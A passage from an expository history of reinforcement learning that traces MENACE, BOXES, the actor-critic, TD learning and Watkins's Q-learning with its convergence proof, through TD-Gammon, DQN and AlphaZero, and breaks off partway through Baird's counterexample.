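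After a win, the operator added three beads of the colour played to each box the machine had used. After a draw, the operator added one bead, and after a loss, removed the bead played. For example, a box for the machine's second move might have four possible moves with three beads each, so every move starts with a probability of 3/12, or 25%. A win raises the chosen move to 6/15, or 40%, while a loss lowers it to 2/11, or about 18%. Boxes for later moves started with fewer beads, so the same adjustment changed the probabilities more. Michie reasoned that later moves usually affected the result more.

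Michie then simulated a similar scheme on a computer, which played about one game a second. When both sides learned, they played at close to expert level after a few hundred games. When only one side learned and the other moved at random, the learner improved but never became infallible. Michie thought the rewards and punishments were too strong, so that early luck biased the program's moves in ways that later games never fully corrected. The next version compared each result with its recent average, so a draw counted as a success for a player that usually lost and as a failure for one that usually won.

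MENACE has no measure of how good a position is. If it opens well and then blunders, it loses a bead for the good opening as well as for the blunder. Over many games the good opening should still end up with more beads than worse ones, but only after being wrongly penalized many times.

In 1968 Michie and R. A. Chambers applied the idea of separate boxes to a control problem. Their program, BOXES, had to balance a pole hinged to a cart by pushing the cart left or right along a short track. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation speed. Since these four quantities vary continuously, Michie and Chambers divided each into a few ranges and gave every combination its own box. With six ranges for the angle and three for each of the others, for example, there are 162 boxes. For each box, the program recorded how long the pole had stayed up after a push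 in each direction, and it favoured the direction with the better record. After 600 trials, it could balance the pole for 72,000 time steps.

If each step with the pole upright earns a reward of 1, these records are estimates of action values. Michie and Chambers had therefore found a way to estimate a central quantity of dynamic programming without knowing any transition probabilities. But BOXES updated its records only when the pole fell, so it learned less often as it improved.

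### Klopf's hedonists and the actor-critic

By the 1970s few AI researchers were working on trial-and-error learning. Barto found that many had switched to learning from correct answers while believing they were still studying trial and error. When a program learns to recognize letters, a teacher supplies the right answer and the program adjusts to reduce its error. A program learning to balance a pole receives only a signal that the pole fell, and has to work out what it should have done. Farley and Clark had started with learning from reward, but their second paper was entirely about classifying patterns. In 1960 Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff described their error-correcting network as learning by "trial and error", although it needed the correct outputs to learn.

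The physiologist Harry Klopf, a senior scientist with the US Air Force, helped revive the older problem. He proposed that each neuron is a hedonist that adjusts its connections to get more of a local equivalent of pleasure and less of the equivalent of pain. The Air Force paid for a project at the University of Massachusetts to find out whether this idea was worth pursuing. Barto joined the project in the late 1970s, and Sutton followed about a year later as a graduate student. In the Communications of the ACM interview *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton recalled Klopf's view that machine learning "had lost the idea of agents that could learn". Barto remembered five years in which the senior researchers left the two of them alone.

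Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) built their best-known early system to balance a pole on a moving cart. The system, described in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, used two simple neuron-like units, a design that researchers now call an *actor-critic*. The actor learned which way to push in each region of the state space. The critic learned to predict failure. The only outside feedback was a signal that the pole had fallen too far or the cart had reached the end of the track.

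The critic allowed each push to be judged immediately. Suppose failure counts as −1 and the critic's prediction for the present region is −0.2. The actor pushes left, and the cart and pole enter a region where the prediction is −0.6. The pole hasn't fallen yet, but the prediction has worsened by 0.4, so the actor becomes less likely to push left in that situation again. If the prediction improves, the push becomes more likely. The critic learns from the same changes, so it also comes to predict failure in regions that tend to lead to dangerous ones.

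This system could balance the pole for more than 60,000 steps by its hundredth trial. BOXES had needed about six times as many trials to balance it for a similar time, though the two figures come from different simulations. Much of the difference is probably because the critic gave the actor useful feedback throughout each trial, while BOXES had to wait until the trial ended.

### Temporal-difference learning

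Sutton developed the critic's learning rule in a 1984 thesis and analysed the general method in 1988 under the name *temporal-difference learning*, or TD learning. Write V(s) for the current estimate of a state's value. The agent leaves state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. The *TD error* is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and the agent moves its estimate by a fraction α of that error:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

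The factory owner from the first section can use this rule without knowing how often a Good machine wears out. Suppose the owner repairs every Worn machine, estimates the values at 60 for Good and 50 for Worn, and sets α to 0.1. The discount factor is still 0.9. A Good machine runs, earns 10 and stays Good. The error is 10 + 0.9 × 60 − 60 = 4, so the estimate for Good rises to 60.4. If the machine had worn out instead, the error would have been 10 + 0.9 × 50 − 60 = −5, and the estimate would have fallen to 59.5.

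The true values under this policy are about 75.6 and 62.0. Once the estimates reach them, the error is about +2.4 when the machine stays Good and −9.8 when it wears out. The machine stays Good four times as often as it wears out, so the errors cancel on average. The rule doesn't include the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 because the machine already stays Good or wears out at those rates.

Actual outcomes depend a lot on luck, so learning from them can be worse than learning from another guess. Suppose the pole enters a region for the first time, then passes into one where it has fallen nine times out of ten, and happens to survive. A program that learns from the outcome will treat the new region as safe, while one that uses TD learning will treat it as dangerous and will probably be right. *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks* (Barto, Sutton and Watkins, 1989) reports Sutton's finding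 that a target based on later estimates, like the one in TD learning, is often a better estimate of the expected return than the actual return is. If the later estimates are wrong, though, TD learning passes their errors back to earlier ones.

The rule came from theories of animal learning, in which a signal that predicts a reward comes to act as a reward itself. Barto and Sutton fully appreciated only later how closely it matched Samuel's method. Wolfram Schultz's laboratory later found that the brain cells that release dopamine respond strongly to a reward only when an animal does not expect it. As the animal learns that a cue comes before the reward, the response moves from the reward to the cue, as a TD error does.

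### Near misses

Samuel and Bellman both published in 1959 on representing values with weighted sums. Samuel's backing-up procedure is also close to the update in value iteration. Yet Samuel's references do not include Bellman, and Barto reports finding no publication in which either man cites the other.

Minsky did notice a connection in 1961. In a footnote about Samuel's program, he wrote that dynamic programming could apply where the backing-up process had a closed analytic form, so that a formula could replace the search. Sutton and Barto suggest in their textbook that this remark may have misled AI researchers into thinking the method worked only for mathematically convenient problems, and so had little to do with theirs. They also credit John Andreae, a researcher in New Zealand whose trial-and-error learning system STeLLA dates from 1963. Andreae mentioned policy iteration in 1969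 but did not connect it to a learning rule.

Ian Witten, whose work grew out of Andreae's, came closer. In 1977 he published an adaptive controller for Markov environments that used the simplest form of what is now called TD learning. The same year, Paul Werbos proposed "heuristic dynamic programming", which learns approximate values in an explicitly dynamic-programming setting. These two papers contained much of what the field would adopt after 1989. Witten's appeared in *Information and Control*, and Werbos's was an article on forecasting global crises in the *General Systems Yearbook*, where few people building game-playing programs were likely to see it.

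### Why the two lines stayed apart

Barto thinks the most plausible reason that Samuel and Bellman missed each other's work is that early AI had too little contact with control engineering and operations research. The gap was still there in 1993, when Larsson translated Samuel's program and BOXES into the terms of control theory in *Adaptation and Learning*, an essay for a course at a Swedish department of automatic control.

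Bellman was interested in learning too, so distance can't be the whole explanation. But Samuel wanted any rule that would improve the program's play, and Bellman and Kalaba's equation for optimal learning was hopeless to solve for checkers.

The usual way of doing dynamic programming also made it look irrelevant. It works back from the last decision to the first, while an agent's experience runs forward. Barto points out that an agent can get the same effect by going through the sequence many times and passing value back one step at each move. The first pass changes only the value of the state just before the reward, the next pass also changes the value of the state before that, and so on back to the start. This is easy to see in TD learning, but much harder to see in a description of dynamic programming that starts at the end.

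Standard dynamic programming also needs the transition probabilities, which a learner usually doesn't have. For this reason, Barto, Sutton and Watkins wrote in 1989 that dynamic programming methods "are not learning methods", but they argued that the theory behind these methods could still help explain learning. Earlier researchers had tended to dismiss the theory along with the methods.

Some AI researchers also misunderstood dynamic programming. Barto cites a 1971 textbook by Nils Nilsson as an example of the view that it was merely a form of breadth-first search, which examines every position one move away, then every position two moves away, and so on. That description leaves out that dynamic programming stores the value of each state it has worked out and can reuse it wherever the state comes up again, as Samuel's checkers program did with its 53,000 stored positions.

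These explanations come mostly from Barto, who took part in the reunion of the fields and was looking back decades later. They fit the record, but it's hard to say how much each one mattered. The neglect of trial-and-error learning may have mattered as much as any of them, since for much of the period few people in AI had a reason to look for the connection.

### What was missing without the theory

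With little help from Bellman, these researchers had found ways to learn values from experience, store them compactly, correct them before the final outcome and use them to improve a policy. They had also worked on problems where standard dynamic programming was impractical. Reinforcement learning therefore owed its basic learning rules much more to psychology and experiment than to the Bellman equation.

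They lacked a clear account of what the learned numbers were supposed to equal and when learning would reach those values. Control engineers knew this was hard. Gaines and Quarmby (1968) observed in *The convergence of adaptive pattern classifiers in control systems* that certain learning devices were fairly simple to analyse as pattern classifiers but much harder to analyse as controllers. A controller has to learn about its environment while acting on it, and it gets feedback only on its overall performance.

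Samuel's later work shows the practical consequences. His second paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), reported a much stronger program that still could not outplay masters. The program replaced the polynomial with tables of feature combinations and learned largely from recorded master games. Samuel expected more training to make it far better, but it didn't, and even ordinary players found ways to lead it into bad positions. In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983), Samuel called its improvement "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign of merit in the method. He wanted to ask checkers masters why they rejected bad moves and to build their answers into the program.

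Samuel's draft dates from the same year as the actor-critic paper. Within a decade, the backgammon program TD-Gammon used a descendant of his original method to play near the level of the world's best players. A theory would not have given Samuel better features or a faster computer, but it might have helped him separate the faults of his program from those of learning by backed-up scores, a method he was ready to abandon.

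Barto and Sutton also had a working system that they did not fully understand. In 1989, six years after the pole balancer, they and Christopher Watkins were still asking what computational task its critic solved. They answered that the critic was approximating the solution to the Bellman equation for whatever policy the actor was following.

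## How did Watkins connect learning to Bellman's equation?

Watkins had started on that answer two years earlier, as an outsider to the field. In *Reinforcement Learning: some history*, he recalls being a "thoroughly unsuccessful graduate student" at Cambridge from 1982 to 1985, trying to formalize Jean Piaget's theories of how intelligence develops in children. He left to work on expert systems and decision trees at the Philips research labs in Surrey, still hoping to finish his doctorate. In 1987 Philips sent him to a machine learning workshop in California, although he had no paper to present. Bored during one talk, he interrupted to ask whether the speaker had done any work on animal learning. The speaker replied that it had "all been done". Sutton liked the question, introduced himself in the coffee break and gave Watkins some reprints, including the 1983 paper on balancing a pole.

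Watkins read that paper repeatedly on the flight home. The algorithm was simple and it worked, but it seemed unrelated to any other theory, like "a new small island that had risen by itself". He felt sure that some framework must explain it, and looked for one in the company library. Luckily, the library was small and a little out of date. There he found Bellman and Dreyfus's *Applied Dynamic Programming* (1962), which taught him what an MDP was and how to calculate an optimal policy.

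Watkins came to Bellman's theory because he had seen an algorithm work, wanted to know why, and went back 25 years for an explanation. The recollection of the library visit is decades old and may be neater than what happened. Other people were close to the same connection. Werbos argued for it again in 1987, and Long-Ji Lin independently arrived at the learning rule that Watkins eventually chose, as Watkins and Dayan (1992) mention in *Q-Learning*. Somebody else would probably have connected learning to Bellman's theory within a few years, because by then there were learning programs that needed explaining.

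### Dynamic programming for a small animal

The methods in the 1962 book needed a fully known MDP, so they did not solve the problem without changes. Watkins imagined a small animal in an MDP whose structure it did not know. At each step, it would observe its state, act, receive a reward and move to the next state. He asked whether the animal could still learn an optimal policy, and how much it would have to remember.

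Watkins's thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), frames the question in terms of behavioural ecology. Ecologists could already use dynamic programming to calculate how an animal ought to behave, but it was implausible that animals did such calculations themselves. Watkins argued that one could organize the calculation in other ways, some of which an animal could manage. He called the general approach *incremental dynamic programming*, in which the animal makes one small revision after each experience instead of repeatedly sweeping through every state. The actor-critic and a family of other algorithms fitted this description. The simplest was *Q-learning*, which, as Sutton and colleagues explained to control engineers, is named only for Watkins's choice of the letter Q for action values.

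Watkins's animal keeps one number for each action in each state and remembers its last state and action for one step. This is far less than Bellman and Kalaba's 1959 decision-maker needed.

### Deriving Q-learning

The Bellman optimality equation has a version for action values:

Q∗(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max over b of Q∗(s′, b)

The value of an action is its expected reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. An agent that doesn't know R or P can't calculate the right-hand side, but it can sample it. It takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in some state s′. With its current estimates Q in place of the true values, the quantity

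r + γ max over b of Q(s′, b)

is one random draw whose average is the right-hand side. A single draw may be far from the average, so the agent moves its estimate only a fraction α of the way towards it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max over b of Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

Q-learning can learn from a single experience because it uses the equation for Q∗, which gives the values of actions. In the equation for V∗, the maximum is outside the average, so the agent would need the expected result of every action before it could pick the largest, and one experience shows only one result of one action. In the equation for Q∗, the maximum is inside the average and applies to numbers the agent already has in its table.

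The owner of the machine from the first section now knows neither the transition probabilities nor the rewards. The table's three entries start at 60 for running a Good machine, 40 for running a Worn one and 36 for repairing a Worn one. The discount factor is 0.9, and α is 0.5 to make the changes easy to see.

| What happens | Target | Entry | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner repairs a Worn machine, pays 6 and gets a Good one | −6 + 0.9 × 60 = 48 | Worn, repair | 36 | 42 |
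| The Good machine runs, earns 10 and wears out | 10 + 0.9 × 42 = 47.8 | Good, run | 60 | 53.9 |
| The Worn machine runs, earns 4 and stays Worn | 4 + 0.9 × 42 = 41.8 | Worn, run | 40 | 40.9 |

The first update changes the owner's policy, because repairing now has a higher entry than running. The second lowers the estimate for running a Good machine, even though the true value is 75.6, because this machine happened to wear out at once. If it had stayed Good, as happens four times out of five, the target would have been 64. The average target is therefore about 60.8, slightly above the old estimate of 60. Over many periods, increases in some entries raise the others until they reach 75.6, 59.8 and 62.0, the values that dynamic programming gives.

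### Doing without the probabilities

An agent that stores only the value of each state needs the transition probabilities both to calculate those values and to choose an action. TD learning made it possible to learn the values without the probabilities, but not to choose an action from them, which is why the pole balancer had a separate actor. A Q-learner stores a value for each action in each state, so it can choose without the probabilities by comparing the entries in one row of its table.

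Q-learning can also correct the mistake of the owner in the first section, who kept repairing because a transition probability was wrong. If a Good machine really stays Good with probability 0.4, the entries for a Worn machine settle at 40 for running and about 38.4 for repairing, so the owner stops repairing.

Barto learned how much this matters when his student Robert Crites applied reinforcement learning to a simulation of four elevators in a ten-floor building. Barto tried to write down the transition probabilities and couldn't. They resulted from passengers arriving, buttons lighting up and cars moving, and the simulated system had more than 10²² states. The learning program only had to run the simulation, where it did better than the best conventional rules that Barto and Crites knew of.

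Another way to deal with unknown probabilities is to estimate them from experience and apply dynamic programming to the estimates. According to Sutton and colleagues, most engineering methods for controlling an unknown Markov process worked this way. They required far more computation at each step than Q-learning, because the controller had to recalculate its policy as the estimates changed. But Q-learning uses each experience once and then discards it. Watkins and Dayan pointed out that the two approaches lie on a continuum. An agent that stores its experiences and replays them through the Q-learning rule learns more from each one. If it replays them indefinitely, it arrives at the policy that dynamic programming would choose for a world that behaved exactly like the recorded sample.

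### Learning about one policy while following another

In the third row of the table, the owner ran a Worn machine, and the target included 42, the entry for repairing it next time, even though the owner may run it again instead. Q-learning uses the best entry in the next state, whatever the agent does there. This is *off-policy* learning, in which an agent learns the values of one policy while behaving according to another. An *on-policy* rule would have used the entry for the action the owner actually took next. If the owner had run the machine again, the target would have been 4 + 0.9 × 40 = 40, and the entry would have stayed at 40, the value of a Worn machine to an owner who never repairs.

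The difference can be large. An owner who repairs a Worn machine only one time in a hundred gets an expected return of about 62 from a Good machine and 41 from a Worn one. With suitably shrinking step sizes, that owner's Q-learning table would still converge to the values of the best policy, because the occasional repairs provide the necessary experience. Convergence would take a long time, but the owner could then read the best policy from the table despite having hardly ever followed it.

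Off-policy learning lets the agent explore without distorting what it learns. A simple way to explore is to usually take the action with the highest entry and occasionally take a random one. Singh and colleagues explain that an on-policy method's estimates depend on how the agent explores, so a proof that they converge has to specify the exploration in more detail. Off-policy learning also doesn't need consecutive experiences, so the owner could update the table from another factory's records, in any order, as long as the machines there behaved like the owner's.

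### The convergence theorem

Watkins and Dayan proved that the entries converge to the optimal action values with probability 1 under the following conditions. The world is a finite MDP with bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1. The agent stores a separate number for every action in every state. For each entry, the step sizes α₁, α₂, α₃ and so on, used in its successive updates, lie between 0 and 1 and satisfy

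α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = ∞  and  α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … < ∞

The first sum can be infinite only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. This condition also rules out steps that shrink too fast. With steps of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the starting guess would always keep about 29% of the weight. Requiring the second sum to be finite rules out steps that shrink too slowly or not at all. With a constant step of 0.1, the estimate would keep moving a tenth of the way toward each new result, even one due to chance. Steps of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy both conditions.

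Watkins and Dayan conceded that endless trials of everything might seem a strong requirement, but argued that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less. They are right when outcomes depend on chance, since any finite number of trials can mislead. Because the theorem requires endless trials, it doesn't guarantee what an agent will have learned by any particular time. Watkins teaches this with a grid of 500 by 500 squares that has a goal and a "puddle" of negative rewards. Value spreads back slowly from the goal, and the agent forms what he calls path habits. In his lecture slides, he follows a learner in such a world for up to five million trials and warns that early chance successes can influence its paths for a long time. Watkins thinks that reinforcement learning "only provides half an algorithm" and that controlling exploration is the other half.

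The proof in the thesis was incomplete. *PhD Thesis*, Watkins's web page for the thesis, calls the proof a sketch. Peter Dayan, then a graduate student in Edinburgh, wrote to point out that it did not show convergence with probability 1, which means that the chance of an agent's estimates failing to settle on the right values in a single run is zero. A weaker result might show only that large errors become less and less likely at any given moment, which would still allow the estimates in a single run to go wrong repeatedly.

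Their joint proof uses an imaginary card game. The agent records the state, action, reward, next state and step size of each experience on a card and adds it to the top of a deck. The bottom card holds the starting guesses. To take an action, a player goes down through the deck to the first card that matches the current state and action, then tosses a biased coin that comes up heads with probability α, the step size on that card. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state and continues with only the cards below it. On tails, the player looks further down for another match. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the starting guess, and the game ends.

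After the first experience in the machine example, the deck has one card above the bottom one. Half the time, a player who repairs a Worn machine gets heads, pays 6 and moves to Good, where the player collects only the starting guess of 60. This outcome is worth −6 + 0.9 × 60, or 48. The other half of the time, the player gets tails and collects the starting guess of 36. The average is 42, the same value that Q-learning produced.

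After any number of experiences, the Q-learning table contains the exact optimal action values of the card game played with those experiences as cards. Watkins and Dayan showed that the game's probabilities and rewards approach those of the real world as the deck grows. A player starting high in a large deck will probably make many moves before running out of cards, and by then discounting has made the starting guesses almost irrelevant. Q-learning never does dynamic programming, but the proof lets us treat it as exactly solving a series of MDPs that become increasingly like the real one.

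### Rereading the earlier algorithms

Barto was on sabbatical at Watkins's old college in the spring of 1989. Watkins took him a draft, Sutton also commented on it, and Barto became the external examiner. Barto's return to the United States set the deadline for the thesis, which Watkins submitted in May. By the end of the year, the three had written two papers that explained the older learning methods in terms of MDPs. One was a technical report, *Learning and Sequential Decision Making*, and the other was the conference paper on neural networks about what the pole balancer's critic computed.

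In the conference paper, Barto and colleagues derived the TD rule from the Bellman equation for a fixed policy by making two substitutions. They replaced the expected reward with the reward the agent received, and the average value of the possible next states with the estimated value of the state it reached. Making the same substitutions in the optimality equation gives Q-learning. Sutton had found the TD rule without this derivation, so the rule didn't originate in dynamic programming, but the derivation showed what the rule was approximating.

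In his thesis, Watkins also gave a reason to trust learning from estimates. An agent can build a learning target from the rewards it collects over n steps and its current estimate of everything after that. Watkins showed that the largest possible error in this target's expected value is always smaller than in the estimate it is meant to correct. With γ = 0.9, a five-step target cuts that error to about 59% of its size, just as five passes of value iteration would.

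Barto and colleagues also compared the actor to the improvement step of Howard's policy iteration, and the critic to the evaluation step. The comparison was approximate because policy iteration finishes evaluating a policy before changing it, while the actor and the critic both change all the time. The proofs for policy iteration therefore did not apply to them. In psychology, rewards correspond to primary reinforcers, such as food, and learned values correspond to secondary reinforcers, the signals that come to act as rewards.

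### How it became the standard account

Within a year, Sutton was using the new account in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (1990). The paper describes Dyna, a design in which an agent learns a model of its world and practises on imagined experiences as well as real ones. Sutton presented the actor-critic version as an approximation to policy iteration and built a second version on Q-learning, which needs one table instead of two. In a small maze, an actor-critic agent with no imagined practice learned only one more step of the route on each early trip. An actor-critic agent with 100 imagined experiences for every real one had usually found the shortest route by its fourth trip.

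Q-learning did better in another experiment. Sutton let the agents learn a short route to the goal, then blocked it and opened a longer one. The actor-critic agent received almost no reward after that, while the Q-learning agents found the new route after about 800 steps. The experiment used one small maze, and Sutton said a thorough comparison still had to be done.

*The Challenge of Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, 1992) introduced a special issue of *Machine Learning* that included Watkins and Dayan's proof. Sutton called the proof a landmark and Q-learning the best understood and most widely used algorithm in the field. He also credited Watkins and Werbos with invigorating the theory of reinforcement learning by linking it to dynamic programming and optimal control. Because there was still no good tutorial on the subject, he recommended Watkins's unpublished thesis as one of the best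 places to start. Barto and Sutton had been mailing photocopies of it to American researchers who asked. In 2019, Barto wrote that most current theory of reinforcement learning used MDPs, and he counted the link to optimal control among the most important results of modern research in the field.

Q-learning was guaranteed to converge correctly only when its values were stored in a table. Watkins had already shown in 1989 that it could fail to do so with other ways of storing them, which large problems required. In 1992 Sutton and colleagues told control engineers that Q-learning had worked with neural networks in simulations. They added that nobody yet knew how far the guarantee extended beyond tables, even to simple weighted sums like those Samuel and Bellman had used in 1959.

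## What did dynamic programming give reinforcement learning: vocabulary, algorithms or guarantees?

The most famous reinforcement learning programs of the following decades used neural networks to estimate values, and nobody had proved that Q-learning or TD learning would work with them. Dynamic programming must therefore have given the field more than convergence proofs. It also gave researchers a common vocabulary and a set of algorithms to approximate. We can judge how much the proofs, vocabulary and algorithms each mattered by looking at the backgammon program TD-Gammon, the video-game program DQN and the board-game program AlphaZero.

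### A common language

Before 1989, Samuel, Witten, Werbos and Sutton had separately invented much the same method of learning from later predictions. Duplication became easier to recognize once people described their problems as MDPs. When Lin independently discovered Q-learning, Watkins and Dayan could see it was the same rule.

The shared description also let researchers reuse each other's techniques. In an MDP, an experience consists of a state, an action, a reward and a next state, whether the agent is a robot or a checkers program. In 1992 Lin proposed *experience replay*, the repeated use of stored experiences. Two decades later DQN's builders could apply the same basic idea to video games.

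The vocabulary also connected reinforcement learning to control theory. According to Barto, people now regard reinforcement learning as a collection of algorithms for approximating solutions to stochastic optimal control problems. By 2004, Barto and Dietterich could present it as one of several research traditions within approximate dynamic programming. Reinforcement learning also contributed ideas to dynamic programming. In the interview with Communications of the ACM, Barto mentioned good results in asynchronous dynamic programming, which updates states in any order instead of sweeping through them all, and in Monte Carlo dynamic programming, which uses random samples.

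Dynamic programming's vocabulary probably did more for the field as a whole than for any one system. A single program could do without it. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995), for example, introduced the learning problem in terms of input patterns, output signals and delayed rewards, which Samuel would have understood.

### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained TD-Gammon by having it play against itself. For any position, its neural network estimates the chance that each side will win a normal game or a *gammon*, which counts double. On its turn, the program scores every position it could move to and picks the best one.

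The network learns by an extended form of TD learning. If it gives White a 50% chance of winning before a move and 60% after it, the error is 10 percentage points, and the program adjusts the network's weights to bring the earlier estimate closer to the later one. The program also corrects the estimates for earlier positions, multiplying the error by a factor λ for each move further back. If λ is 0.7, it treats the error as 7 points for the position before and 4.9 points for the one before that. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next prediction.

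TD-Gammon's network began with random weights, and its first games often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. With only the raw board as input, the best version matched Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on expert games, after 200,000 games. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the input, and TD-Gammon became far stronger than any earlier program. In 1991 it lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players. A later version, which also searched two moves ahead, lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. Experts changed how they opened the game after studying the program's analysis.

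Barto thought reinforcement learning was slow until he compared it with ordinary dynamic programming. By his rough calculation, the fastest computers of the time would have needed over 1,000 years for one sweep through backgammon's 10²⁰ or so states, and dynamic programming needs many sweeps. The reinforcement learning program TD-Gammon needed more than a million games. A million games of 55 moves contain at most 55 million different positions, about one in two trillion of the total. The program could ignore the rest because most of them almost never come up in play. It came close enough to the perfect strategy to play at the level of the best humans, though exact dynamic programming would eventually have found the perfect strategy itself.

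Little of this came from Bellman. Tesauro could have built the same program if nobody had connected Sutton's learning rule to dynamic programming.

TD learning may not even have been necessary. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, trained a similar network without value learning. They started with all 3,980 weights at zero, added random noise to make a challenger, and had the two networks play a few games. If the challenger won clearly, they moved the champion's weights 5% of the way toward it. After 100,000 rounds, their best network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Pollack and Blair concluded that TD learning was "not essential" to TD-Gammon's success and that much of the credit belonged to backgammon itself. Dice force a program that plays itself into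 a wide variety of positions, and one lucky roll can reverse a game until near the end, so a slightly better player keeps getting chances to win.

Tesauro (1998) replied in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* by testing his 1992 networks against the same opponent. The one closest in design to Pollack and Blair's won about 56% of its games, compared with 40 to 45% for theirs. Tesauro estimated the difference at 400 to 550 points on the rating scale for human players, roughly the gap between an average player and a world-class one. When he repeated their experiment, the weights stayed so small that the network could compute little more than a weighted sum of its inputs. So backgammon is easy enough for a crude method to learn to play decently, but TD learning produced a much stronger player with the same kind of network.

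### DQN

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind took TD-Gammon as their precedent and asked what the same approach could do after two decades of improvements in hardware and neural networks. Their program, the *deep Q-network* (DQN), learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen.

DQN uses much more of Bellman's work than TD-Gammon does. Its learning target is Watkins's sampled form of Bellman's optimality equation, the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. A table would need an entry for every possible screen, so DQN uses a network to output the action values. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between each output and its target.

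The MDP framework also explains why DQN's input combined the last few frames of a game. A single frame shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving, so it is not a state in Bellman's sense.

Two additions made the learning more stable. The first was Lin's experience replay. Successive frames are nearly identical, so a network that learns from them in order trains on long runs of similar examples. DQN stored its experiences and sampled them at random, which mixed old with new. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) notes that replay also lets an agent learn more than once from a rare event. In that paper, replaying the most informative experiences more often improved DQN on 41 of 49 games. Researchers had earlier used a similar idea to decide which states to update first in dynamic programming.

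The second addition, in the 2015 version, was a *target network*, an older copy of the network. The program uses this copy to calculate the targets and replaces it from time to time. Otherwise, raising the value of one screen would also raise the value of the very similar screen that follows, and therefore the target. Using the older copy makes the program work more like value iteration, which calculates all the new values from the old ones before replacing any of the old ones.

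DQN reached human-level scores on many Atari games. Dynamic programming supplied the equation that DQN was trained to satisfy, and researchers found by experiment how to make a neural network approximately satisfy it.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which DeepMind published in 2017, learned Go, chess and shogi by playing itself. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. Before each move, the program uses the rules of the game to explore hundreds of continuations, spending more time on those that look promising. It then favours the moves it explored most.

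Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 60% and another 10%. The search finds a strong reply to the first move and changes the probabilities to 20% and 65%. The program trains the network on these new probabilities, so that next time it will give the better move a higher probability without a search. It also trains the network to predict the result of the game. The next search then starts from a better network and can find still better moves.

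This is very close to Howard's policy iteration. The games show how good the current policy is, and the search improves it. David Silver and colleagues had already described the search in AlphaZero's immediate predecessor as a way of improving a policy, and the whole method as a form of policy iteration. But Howard's theorem does not apply, because it requires exact values and an improvement step that covers every state. A search that relies on a faulty network can replace a good move with a bad one.

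The control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas goes further and treats AlphaZero as a clear case of approximate dynamic programming. In a 2022 book on its lessons for control, he argues that the program plays so much better with search than its network does alone because looking ahead and then applying the network's estimates amounts to one step of Newton's method for solving the Bellman equation. Newton's method is a standard way to solve equations, and near the solution each step removes most of the remaining error. A rough value function can therefore be enough if the program improves on it during play.

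The reinforcement learning researcher Seohong Park emphasizes in the 2025 essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable* that AlphaZero used no TD learning on board games. This is compatible with Bertsekas's account, because although AlphaZero learned values from final results instead of from later estimates, it improved its policy by looking ahead and backing up values, as dynamic programming does. But game programmers had used this kind of lookahead since the 1950s, so Bertsekas's account is better at explaining why AlphaZero works than where it came from.

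### What the theorems covered

By 1994, Tommi Jaakkola, Michael Jordan and Satinder Singh, and separately John Tsitsiklis, had proved convergence for tables without Watkins and Dayan's imaginary card game. They treated each update as a step of value iteration or policy evaluation with random noise added. The contraction property pulls the estimates toward the solution, and shrinking step sizes average out the noise. This connected Q-learning and TD learning to mathematics that statisticians had been developing since 1951.

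None of the three game programs could use a table. They needed *function approximation*, which means calculating values from a limited number of adjustable weights. Changing a weight to correct the value of one state also changes the values of other states. This lets the program generalize, but it also undermines the proofs.

The main positive result came from Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy, who showed in 1997 that TD learning converges when an agent follows a fixed policy and estimates the policy's values as a weighted sum of features. Once it has converged, the average squared error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest that any choice of weights could achieve. This limit is 10 times the minimum for γ = 0.9 and 100 times for γ = 0.99.

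An agent that is trying to improve keeps changing its policy. In *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, Gordon studied agents that change their policy between games or trials. He proved that the weights of two TD methods stay within a bounded region, though they might oscillate forever. One of these methods was the simplest form of TD-Gammon's algorithm. Gordon noted in a footnote that the proof did not cover TD-Gammon itself, because TD-Gammon used a neural network instead of a weighted sum. He also acknowledged that the bound was too loose to show that the values would be useful.

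### Baird's counterexample

In 1995 Leemon Baird showed how badly things could go wrong even with weighted sums. One version of his example has seven states. Every reward is zero, so every true value is zero. The policy to be evaluated always moves to the seventh state and stays there. There are eight weights, and the estimated values are

V(1) = 2w₁ + w₈, V(2) = 2w₂ + w₈, … , V(6) = 2w₆ + w₈

V(7) = w₇ + 2w₈

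Setting all the weights to zero gives exactly the right values. But suppose w₇ starts at 10 and the other weights at 1. The first six states then each have a value of 3, and the seventh has a value of 12. With γ = 0.99, the target for every state is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88, because the policy always leads to the seventh state. The error is 8.88 for each of the first six states and −0.12 for the seventh.

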